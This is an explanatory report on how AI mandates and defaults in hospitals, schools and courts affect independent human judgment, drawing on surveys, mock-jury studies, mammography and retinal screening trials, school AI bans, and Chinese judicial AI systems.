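In March 2026 the American Medical Association announced that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) are physicians who reported "any awareness or use" of AI, including 9% who weren't sure which tools their practice offered. In the survey, 72% of physicians used at least one tool.

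Most of that use was for paperwork and reading. Of the physicians surveyed, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 28% to document visits and billing. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The 17% figure is probably out of date, since *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a newer survey in which AI use rose sharply during the year, including for clinical decisions.

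None of these figures shows whether AI use is compulsory, and examples of formal mandates are hard to find. HealthLeaders' *Physician AI Adoption Surges* (2026) told hospital executives that adoption was "no longer optional", but named no rule requiring clinicians to use AI. *Ochsner Health provides the AI support physicians are looking for* (Robeznieks, 2025) describes mandatory courses at Ochsner Health in New Orleans, but physicians have to take them only if they want to use certain tools, such as one that summarises patients' charts.

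China has come closest to a national requirement. In November 2025, five government authorities set a goal for AI to assist diagnosis and treatment in practically all primary-care institutions, including village clinics, by 2030. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) adds that larger hospitals are to adopt AI widely for reading medical images. The targets apply to institutions, so a doctor could still ignore the software. But a clinic that has to show it uses AI will probably put the software's answer on the doctor's screen.

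### Alerts that become orders

Nurses have less freedom than doctors to ignore a default, because a hospital protocol can turn an alert into an instruction. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Nevada in which a hospital's AI system flagged a patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start them. Hart had seen that the patient had a dialysis catheter and feared that the fluids would end up in her lungs. He refused, even after the charge nurse repeated the order. A doctor who overheard the argument instead prescribed a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure.

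Hart caught the problem because he examined the patient himself, but he also needed a doctor to take his side. The hospital wouldn't discuss the case, but said AI supports its staff's judgment and doesn't replace it.

Staff and managers can disagree about whether a protocol is compulsory. At UC Davis Health in California, Melissa Beebe drew blood from a patient after a sepsis alert that she thought was wrong, and the test came back negative. She believed that she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she made a mistake. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, the hospital said that the protocol was recommended but not required, and that nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly violate standards of care.

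Some hospitals require staff to consider the AI's output. A nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, and estimated that about half are false alarms. Such a rule leaves the decision to the nurse, but evaluating the alerts takes time from other patients.

In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous AI tools, including those that diagnose or prescribe, to be used "at the direction of the treating physician". Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, traces the policy to a resolution from Texas, where doctors worried about AI replacing a physician's decisions. So far the policy only commits the AMA to lobbying. A physician who directs a tool can presumably decline to follow it, but the policy doesn't clearly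 stop an employer from requiring physicians to consult one, and it gives a nurse in Hart's position no new right to refuse.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

Courts have set few precedents on how AI changes a doctor's liability, so most of the evidence comes from mock juries. In one experiment, jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. When the AI had also missed the bleed, jurors sided with the patient about half the time, according to *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025). When the AI had flagged it, they sided with the patient 72.9% of the time. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the figure was 78.7% in a similar case about a missed lung cancer.

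Jurors were more lenient when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third when told how many of the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

A doctor can lose sympathy for disagreeing with AI even if it didn't recommend the better treatment. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and had either followed or rejected the AI's recommendation. Respondents rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

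| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians also took part, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, they too thought rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it.

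These experiments are about doctors who disagree with AI, so they don't show that working without AI is risky. If a doctor never used AI, the patient's lawyer has no contrary AI opinion to show a jury. That could change if courts came to regard AI as part of normal care, or if lawyers started running old scans through it. For now, the legal pressure seems stronger on doctors who already have AI, particularly where its findings stay on file. *Radiologist burnout*, a January 2026 article, notes that some institutions keep permanent records of the AI's findings on their images.

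Hospitals can reduce this pressure by having doctors make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment in which nearly 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once and disagreed with the AI. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's answer. An independent first reading can therefore protect the doctor as well as the patient, though it takes more time.

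In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients and published a brief that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Legal protection might make it easier for clinicians to disagree with AI, but it could also make it safer for them to follow AI without checking.

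### Two readers for every mammogram

In double reading, two radiologists independently judge the same mammogram. If they disagree, an experienced colleague or a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a programme where the first two radiologists can't see each other's opinions, but the third can see both.

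European guidelines recommend double reading because one reader misses too many cancers. But experienced breast radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries find double reading hard to sustain. In those countries, the realistic alternative to AI may be a longer wait or a tired second reader.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether AI could take over much of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI.

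The AI, a commercial product called Transpara, gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The scores are calibrated so that each is given to about a tenth of mammograms, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

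Under that rule, about nine in ten women lose their second human reader. The average mammogram gets 1.1 human readings instead of 2, a 45% reduction, which is close to the trial's 44%.

The most important result is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

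| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, which is just within the trial's requirement that AI be no more than 20% worse. Even at the unfavourable end, AI would add only about three interval cancers for every 10,000 women. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 compared with 48, so the AI doesn't seem to have missed the more dangerous ones.

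The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Together with the interval cancers, it implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Screening therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have made the woman ill. Longer follow-up would help to show how many there were of each.

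MASAI is still strong evidence that a screening programme can remove a human reader without leaving patients worse off. It is a large randomised trial in a working programme, and it measured the cancers that screening missed as well as those it found. For everyday errors, at least, the AI and one radiologist made up for the loss of the second radiologist's judgment.

One reason may be that AI and radiologists tend to miss different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI more often missed very small growths without calcium deposits, while people more often missed larger growths with calcium deposits. Two radiologists with similar training may therefore miss more of the same cancers than a radiologist and an AI would. The AI also directs the second reader to the mammograms most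 likely to contain cancer, where another look is most useful.

### Faults that appear after a trial

MASAI tested particular software with women screened in 2021 and 2022 and the radiologists working then. If a later version gave low scores to some kind of cancer, only one radiologist would read those mammograms, and that radiologist would see the AI's reassuring score. Some radiologists would probably defer to it, as many did to the wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In ordinary double reading, two people would read the mammograms without seeing an AI score. The people running the programme might not notice the missed cancers for a long time, because interval cancers can take two years to appear.

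Software can also perform worse in a new place, even without an update. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI on retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. The AI was set to catch 99% of cases, but it caught only about 93% for two of the three diseases. The researchers suspect that the patients and cameras differed from those in the development data, although their strict definition of a correct diagnosis may also have contributed. They recommend that hospitals test the software locally and retest it whenever it changes.

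The radiologists in MASAI had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. Their successors may learn with the AI's marks on the screen, and will get less practice if the programme needs 44% fewer readings. In the AMA's survey, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills because of AI, but only 28% were that concerned about losing their own. These are opinions, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether skills decline. Still, a trial with experienced readers can't measure how good the single reader will be in 20 years.

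One trial also could not show what would happen if many countries depended on the same product. Researchers have already tested Transpara in several screening populations, including as an extra reader in Germany. If all those programmes came to rely on it and it consistently missed certain cancers, a country that compared its interval cancers with its neighbours' might see nothing unusual.

### Keeping the AI separate

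In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious.

Two radiologists and the AI all judged the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare combinations of readers. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with half as many independent human readings. But the number of cases that needed discussion rose by 38%, according to Sossavi and colleagues, so part of the saved time went into settling disagreements. Two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

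That last result bears on a question MASAI left open, which is whether a second radiologist still adds anything once AI is in use. MASAI compared AI and usually one radiologist with two radiologists, but had no group in which every mammogram got the AI and two radiologists. It therefore shows only that the AI can replace most second readings. A programme with enough radiologists could use AI to find more cancers rather than to save work.

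The two designs also differ when the AI misses a cancer. In MASAI, the radiologist can see the AI's low score. In ScreenTrustCAD, even a single remaining radiologist would judge the mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and could send it for discussion. This independence leads to more disagreements, and its benefit depends on how people settle them.

### How second readers treat the AI's mistakes

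Sossavi and colleagues tested whether radiologists correct an AI as readily as they correct a colleague. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision. Half the time, the researchers told these four whether the marks came from AI or a person.

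Second readers were about twice as likely to correct a first reader's mistake if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. They corrected the AI in 19% of readings when they knew it was an AI and in 14% when they didn't. This is the opposite of automation bias. The second readers had received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures, which may have helped.

However, part of the difference may come from the kind of mistake. The AI raised many false alarms over calcium deposits, and radiologists dismissed 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless deposits but only 21% of those over harmless masses. The analysis accounts for whether the first reader was right but not for how obvious each error was, so the AI may have made more mistakes that were easy to spot.

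This extra scrutiny didn't improve the final decisions. They were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI raised so many false alarms that even alert second readers failed to dismiss many of them. Suspicion also led second readers to dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly marked in 13 readings, while none dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had marked. Sossavi and colleagues point to a similar finding from ScreenTrustCAD, where consensus discussions gave less weight to the AI's warnings than to a radiologist's.

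The second readers were much worse at finding cancers that the first reader had missed. The first reader, human or AI, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of them. The five radiologists who read first had found 84% of cancers on their own. If the second readers had been equally good and their errors independent of the first reader's, they would have found about 44 of the 52. Some of the missed cancers were probably hard for everyone to find, and the lack of a mark may also have reassured the second reader. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody did a second reading without seeing the first.

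The study was small, one of its authors worked for the AI's maker, and a far higher share of the women had cancer than in ordinary screening. Its comparisons between AI and human first readers are more reliable than its absolute rates.

### Errors that arbitration can't correct

To prevent the AI's answers from influencing the specialists, Baek and colleagues had three retina specialists label 6,904 photographs without seeing the AI's output or one another's answers. The researchers then used those labels to simulate a system in which the AI and one specialist judge each photograph, and a second specialist decides if they disagree. This system needed 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists judge each photograph and a third settles disagreements.

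For two of the three diseases, the system with AI was about as accurate as the one without it. But arbitration corrected the AI's false alarms far more often than its misses:

| Disease | AI's false alarms corrected | AI's misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 64–94% of 358 | 3–30% of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% of 72 | 46–54% of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | almost all of 492 | 0 or 1 of 2 |

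The ranges depend on which specialists took part. A miss is corrected only if the first specialist disagrees with the AI and the second agrees with the first. If each specialist independently caught 85% of the AI's misses, both would catch 72%. The results for macular degeneration were far lower, so the specialists must often have overlooked the same cases as the AI.

Arbitration can also discard correct answers. The AI alone found 93% of macular degeneration, but the system found only 84% when it included the two specialists who diagnosed the disease least often. Those specialists outvoted the AI on more than 80 photographs where it was right. Two specialists could therefore judge independently of the AI and still make the result worse than the AI's alone.

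The simulation may have favoured the system without AI, because the specialists' own labels helped determine the correct answers. Two of the researchers worked for the AI's maker. In a real clinic, unlike in the simulation, the person settling a disagreement would usually see the earlier opinions and might be swayed by them.

To limit that influence, Baek and colleagues also recommend that readers record their own judgments first, and that clinics check whether later changes to those judgments made them more accurate. This doesn't help when the AI and the first specialist both miss a case, because they agree and nobody asks for another opinion. To find those cases, a clinic would have to send some photographs to another specialist even when the first two judgments match.

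## What do AI requirements in schools and universities do to independent judgment?

A hospital can keep an unaided second reader only if someone has learned to read scans without AI, and that depends on schools and universities. Experienced professionals who fall out of practice may recover a skill, which people who never learned it can't do. A hospital that ran short of unaided readers in 2026 would also have to wait decades for schools to supply more, because an American child who started first grade that autumn won't finish training as a radiologist until about 2051.

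An AI requirement doesn't have to cause a shortage. Students can learn how AI works without using it much, or use it in only one course. A student who takes a single course on AI and does the rest of a degree without AI gets nearly as much practice at independent work as one who never took the course.

### What universities require

In December 2025 the trustees of Purdue University in Indiana made an "AI working competency" a graduation requirement for undergraduates entering its main campus from autumn 2026. In its announcement, *Purdue unveils comprehensive AI strategy; trustees approve 'AI working competency' graduation requirement*, the university says students must be able to "understand and use the latest AI tools effectively" in their field, and to explain and defend decisions that draw on AI.

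Purdue University's AI requirement takes up little of a degree. The university approved 22 courses that satisfy it, each worth one to four credit hours, according to its *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*. An American bachelor's degree usually takes about 120 credits, so a single course is about 1% to 3% of it. The university also puts more weight on deciding whether AI suits a task than on operating the tools, which most students can already do. A graduate who has learned when not to use AI could be a better independent judge than one who has never thought about it.

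Ohio State University started a year earlier, with the class of 2029. New students must complete a course on generative AI and a series of workshops, according to Insight Into Academia's *Ohio State Makes AI Fluency a Graduation Requirement for Undergraduates*. Nolan (2025), in *Ohio State University is requiring every student to use AI in class*, reports that hands-on experience with AI tools is a core expectation for every undergraduate. The programme doesn't require students to use AI in every class, despite that headline, but Ohio State wants AI education in all majors, so its programme may reach further into ordinary courses than Purdue's.

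Neither Purdue's announcements nor the coverage of Ohio State's programme mentions an exemption for students who object to AI. Professors seem to have more freedom, because students meet the requirement in designated courses and other teachers can keep AI out of their own assignments.

Both universities justify their programmes mainly by the job market. Walter Carter, who was Ohio State's president when it announced the programme, expected AI to affect every job in every industry. Insight Into Academia cites a Brookings Institution analysis which found that the number of US job listings in which employers ask for AI skills rose 619% in ten years, but it is hard to judge that increase without knowing how many there were at the start. Purdue also gives a reason that critics of mandates might share. Its senior vice provost, Haley Oliver-Jischke, wants graduates to lead AI systems "rather than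 letting AI lead them".

Some academics see AI requirements as a threat to academic freedom, which includes a teacher's freedom to decide how to teach a subject. The American Association of University Professors, in *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025), called for academics to have a say in which AI tools their institutions adopt and to be able to opt out of using them. The objection is weaker against a required course than against a rule about how professors teach or grade, because universities already require writing and mathematics. At Purdue, a faculty-led curriculum council also approved the new courses. But Purdue's trustees gave the provost authority over the standards, and the provost has asked every college to set up a board of employers to help revise them each year. If employers began to expect AI in all coursework, professors might find it harder to have students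 write without it.

National programmes also distinguish between learning about AI and using it. Beijing's schools have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025, but China's education ministry issued guidelines in May 2025 that forbid primary pupils from using open-ended AI generators on their own. The United Arab Emirates requires AI lessons from kindergarten to twelfth grade, while Norway has moved to ban generative AI for students through seventh grade, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What We're Reading* (2026). The two policies are largely compatible, since a school can teach children how a chatbot works without letting them write essays with it.

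### The moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, restricted students' use of generative AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out New York's policy, and *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) describes Los Angeles's.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
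|---|---|---|
| Students covered | Preschool to eighth grade (about age 14), nearly 600,000 | All grades, about 378,000 |
| What the district bars | Software with generative AI that students use directly | Generative AI tools on district laptops and tablets |
| Duration | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Next step | Advisory report due in April 2027 | Committee recommendations due by the end of the school year |

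New York still allows assistive technology for students with disabilities and necessary tools for English learners. In high schools, it permits AI in some career courses and in five pilot programmes with at most 50,000 students. The younger students make up two-thirds of enrolment, which leaves about 300,000 in high school, so the pilots can reach about one in six of them. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* gives pilot students only 15 minutes a week for Quill, a reading and writing tool, and 20 for Edia, a mathematics tool that they may not use for homework.

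New York sharply limits how much high school students use AI, but it also requires each of them to complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses.

New York's rules for teachers protect independent judgment more directly. Teachers may use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide a student's placement, promotion or graduation. If thousands of teachers graded with one model, a student whose writing it scored too low could get the same unfair grade every year. When teachers grade the work themselves, a later teacher may notice the student's ability.

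The Los Angeles ban mainly affects teenagers. Until September, students could use approved AI tools only if they were at least 13 and had completed lessons in digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive's *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (2026). By contrast, New York's rule applies mainly to children below high school.

The Los Angeles and New York school districts have both restricted AI before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but within months both were moving towards allowing it (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). In March 2026 New York was still proposing to leave most decisions about student use to individual teachers, but it dropped that draft after parents protested. Organised parents would probably make another reversal harder, but a one-year pause covers only a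 small part of a child's education.

The bans also have drawbacks. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, says in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) that technology can help teachers adapt lessons for students with special needs or limited English. New York's exceptions address much of that concern, but they don't help an ordinary student who is stuck on a problem and has nobody at home to ask.

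### Can a school switch AI off?

A school that wants students to work without AI needs software that doesn't include it. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes a complete ban as very difficult and perhaps impossible, because companies have built generative AI into products such as Canva, PowerPoint and translation tools. New York officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs but didn't name the programs, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

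Students may also find a built-in AI feature before their teachers do. LAist's *His students suddenly started getting A's* describes an English teacher in Los Angeles whose struggling students began doing unexpectedly well on tests. The teacher suspected they were cheating but couldn't work out how until a student demonstrated the latest version of Google Lens, a visual search tool.

Google's products have become the main test of how much control schools have over AI. In 2026 Google added a Gemini tab to Google Classroom, the platform many schools use for assignments. The tab was on by default in schools that had already given students access to Google's Gemini chatbot or its notebook tool, and several administrators learned of it only afterwards, according to Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools*. Education Week (2026) reports that Google said it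 had announced the plan in June and that districts could turn Gemini off at any time.

On 3 November Google announced the opposite default. From 2027, Gemini and Google Search will both be off for students until an administrator turns them on. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, took this to mean that schools refusing Gemini would also lose Search. Google then clarified that administrators can turn on Search and leave Gemini off. But Search has its own AI features, including AI Overviews summaries, and Google plans no version for schools without them (*Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains*, 2026).

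Google says the new controls give administrators more authority. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los angeles school board's AI committee, called the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that Los Angeles has used another company's app to block AI Overviews. Districts could also switch search engines, so Google can't force AI on students outright, but it can make avoiding AI so inconvenient that most schools don't try.

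Employers usually choose to build AI into the default workflow, but these schools want to keep it out and their suppliers set the default. Repealing every formal mandate would not remove that pressure from suppliers.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Parents and universities disagree partly because the evidence on learning is mixed. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, chatbots meant to help students learn a subject, reported different results in 2026.

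The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026). Teachers led students in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks, and mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind describes this as more than a year of typical progress, which implies students there usually gain less than 0.26 standard deviations in a year. Stronger students gained the most. Google was testing its own product, though random assignment makes it harder to skew the result by choosing favourable students.

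*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) tested Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of regular use. If one student in five used a tutor and gained 0.25 standard deviations, for instance, the average for all students would rise by only 0.05.

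*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026; a different paper from the fractions experiments) found that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The study compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors. The students may have asked the tutor for answers instead of practising, a habit that went with worse unaided results in the fractions experiments. But students at a US university can also use an ordinary chatbot whenever they like, so the trial probably compares more AI use with less, rather than with none.

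The teacher's role may explain part of the disagreement, since the largest gain came where teachers directed the work. It can't explain all of it, because the trials also differed in country, age, subject and length. A student in Sierra Leone may have had few other sources of help, while the university students could presumably ask an instructor or a classmate. The results don't support a general claim that AI tutors help or harm learning, and a school that requires one should expect the effect to depend heavily on how teachers use it.

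### Scores and judgment

Higher scores matter for independent checking because people can't catch a mistake in work they don't understand. If the students in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics, more of them may one day be able to tell when a calculation is wrong. The Sierra Leone result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that any use of AI in school weakens students' abilities.

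But a student can be good at solving problems and still accept a wrong answer from a tutor that is nearly always right. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions knew how to read mammograms. Courses like Purdue's are meant to teach students to be more critical and may help, but a course in AI literacy didn't fully protect physicians from faulty AI advice.

Average scores also can't show whether students make the same mistakes. If students all learned the same misconceptions from one AI tutor, they could get the same questions wrong with no change in anyone's score. Teachers and textbooks spread misconceptions too, but a teacher's misconceptions reach a few classes a year, while those of a popular AI tutor could reach students in many countries.

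Researchers could test for both problems fairly easily. Some months after a trial, they could take the AI away and ask students to find planted mistakes in worked solutions, telling half the students that an AI wrote them. They could also check whether students who had the same tutor chose the same wrong answers more often than other students did. Ordinary grades are a poor substitute for these tests, especially when AI may have helped with the work. In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 57% of teachers said AI makes it harder to gauge what students know.

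### Could the districts serve as a comparison?

New York and Los Angeles have limited AI, while other districts continue to allow it. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) found no consistent rules across the country. Students in these districts could be compared in a few years, but the comparison would be hard to interpret for several reasons.

The districts chose their own policies, and parents who campaign against AI in school may also supervise homework more closely, so their children might do better under any policy. Both districts also limited screen time in the same year. If students' unaided writing improved, it would be unclear whether the cause was the loss of chatbots or the extra hours with paper and classmates.

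The bans also don't stop students from using AI on their own phones and computers. In Los Angeles, the filter works on a personal device only while the student is signed in to a district profile. Suppose using AI for schoolwork lowers unaided scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a ban reduces the share of students who use it from 80% to 60%. The district's average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations, which researchers could easily miss among the other differences between cities. They might then conclude that AI does no harm, when in fact the ban had changed too few students' behavior for the harm to be detected.

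New York also lacks a good baseline, because officials have admitted they have little data on how much its schools used AI before. A single year is probably too short for anything but a large effect to appear. Chicago might eventually provide a longer test, since candidates for its school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

The pilots in New York's high schools could give a fairer comparison than whole districts. If more schools apply than the city can accept, it could choose among them by lottery, and the schools that lost would resemble those that won. The city instead reviews applications case by case, so schools with more enthusiastic or better organised staff may be more likely to get a place. Students in both groups would also need to take the same test on paper, including some questions where they have to find the mistake in someone else's answer.

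## Can courts and lawyers still catch each other's errors when all use AI?

A court case passes through several people who have reason to look for mistakes. Each side's lawyer checks the other's arguments, because finding a flaw may win the case. In American courts, the judge's law clerk, often a recent graduate, looks up the laws and past rulings that both sides cite and may draft the decision. The judge then decides, and the losing side can usually appeal to a higher court.

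Opposing lawyers have a stronger motive to disagree than two radiologists do, which should protect them from some automation bias. But they can only challenge mistakes they notice. If both lawyers ask similar AI models what a statute means and get the same wrong answer, neither will argue for the right one. The judge may not think of it either, since courts mostly decide the questions the parties raise, and many appeal courts are reluctant to consider an argument that nobody made at trial. Some mistakes could also keep a case from being filed. If a lawyer wrongly concluded from a model's answer that the deadline for suing had passed, the client might give up, and no opponent, clerk or judge would look at the question.

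Suppose the opposing lawyer, the clerk and the judge each miss 30% of the errors in a legal argument. If they miss them independently, 27 errors in 1,000 get past all three. Now suppose they all rely on similar AI tools, and as a result all three miss the same 10% of errors. If each also independently misses 22% of the remaining errors, each still misses about 30% overall, but about 110 errors in 1,000 get past all three.

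### Must Chinese judges consult AI?

In 2022, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that Chinese judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice. Judges reportedly followed the advice to save themselves trouble. If this requirement were the national rule, it would be one of the strictest AI mandates in any profession.

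Chen's article drew on a paper by the head of the information centre at the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, and several colleagues (Xu, Sun et al., 2022). The paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court*, describes a network of systems that reaches every judge's desktop and "can provide" judges with relevant laws, similar cases, draft documents and corrections. Its English version mentions no duty to consult the AI or to justify rejecting its advice.

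That December the court issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (2022), which contradict Chen's account more directly. Under article 5, AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced it becomes, and its results are only for reference. All users may decline AI assistance or stop using it. The opinions did require courts themselves to develop AI systems by 2025, according to China Daily's *Chinese courts must implement AI system by 2025* (2022).

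The opinions show that no such rule has been national policy since they came out. They don't rule out one earlier that year, because they came out after Chen's article. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

Responsibility for their rulings gives judges a reason to check the AI's advice, but it doesn't guarantee that they will judge independently. A judge who expects to be blamed for a bad ruling may feel safer following the official software's advice.

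### Similar cases and deviation warnings

Since July 2020, China has required judges to search for similar past cases in certain situations, such as when the law is unclear or when a court president asks for a search. They must put the results in the case file. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) notes that an ordinary keyword search is enough, so a judge can comply without AI. Beijing's high court went further and asked for a search in all ordinary civil cases, according to the law firm Han Kun.

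In 2024 the Supreme People's Court added a database of edited cases that it had reviewed and approved. *Update on the People's Court Case Database* (Finder, 2024) reports that judges must include it in their similar-case searches and that their use of it counts in performance evaluations. When Finder asked some experienced judges about it, all said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped. Several complained that it held too few cases. It had 4,338 at the time, while Chinese courts hear millions of cases a year.

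A duty to search becomes much more like the rule Chen described when software chooses the cases and warns judges who depart from them. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, found such systems through fieldwork and court documents. Judges who set off a warning had to justify the deviation to their court's leadership before proceeding. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a system that drafts rulings. *China* (2025), a survey by Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes a Jiangsu platform that predicts a sentence, compares it with the judge's and issues a warning if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold.

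Chen's account is probably wrong about the national rules but close to what happens in some courts. National policy leaves AI optional, while some local software comes close to requiring judges to consult it and justify any departure from it. Luo doesn't say how many courts work this way, and the Blavatnik survey also describes sentencing tools that judges are free to ignore.

Deviation warnings can expose a careless or corrupt ruling, and they help people with similar cases get similar results. But they compare each ruling with earlier ones, so they can't detect a mistake that the earlier rulings share, and a judge who corrected such a mistake would set off the warning. Luo also argues that appeals are becoming less meaningful, because the first decision already has the algorithm's apparent approval. If the appeal judges use the same software, they may see the same earlier cases and find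 nothing unusual.

### From Shenzhen to the whole country

In June 2024, courts in Shenzhen, China, began using a language model to help write rulings. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes how the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. This resembles the safeguard of having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's.

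However, the judge may have used AI before making that initial decision. Yicai's *AI Takes Part in More Than 600,000 Shenzhen Cases* (2026) reports that the system can also summarise the facts, identify the points in dispute and suggest questions for the hearing. If the summary leaves out an important document, a judge who relies on it will decide without knowing what is missing. But AI can also catch an oversight. One experienced judge told Liu that people can miss details in a complicated company case even after writing everything down, whereas the AI doesn't forget them.

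Writing out the reasons for a decision is also a check, because a judge who can't find a good argument for a ruling may realise it is wrong. A model that can produce a well-organised argument for either side removes the difficulty of finding one. Liu calls the possible result an "echo" of the judge's bias, but stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence that it happens. He thinks the system's benefits are large and its risks small, partly because judges might otherwise use commercial chatbots privately.

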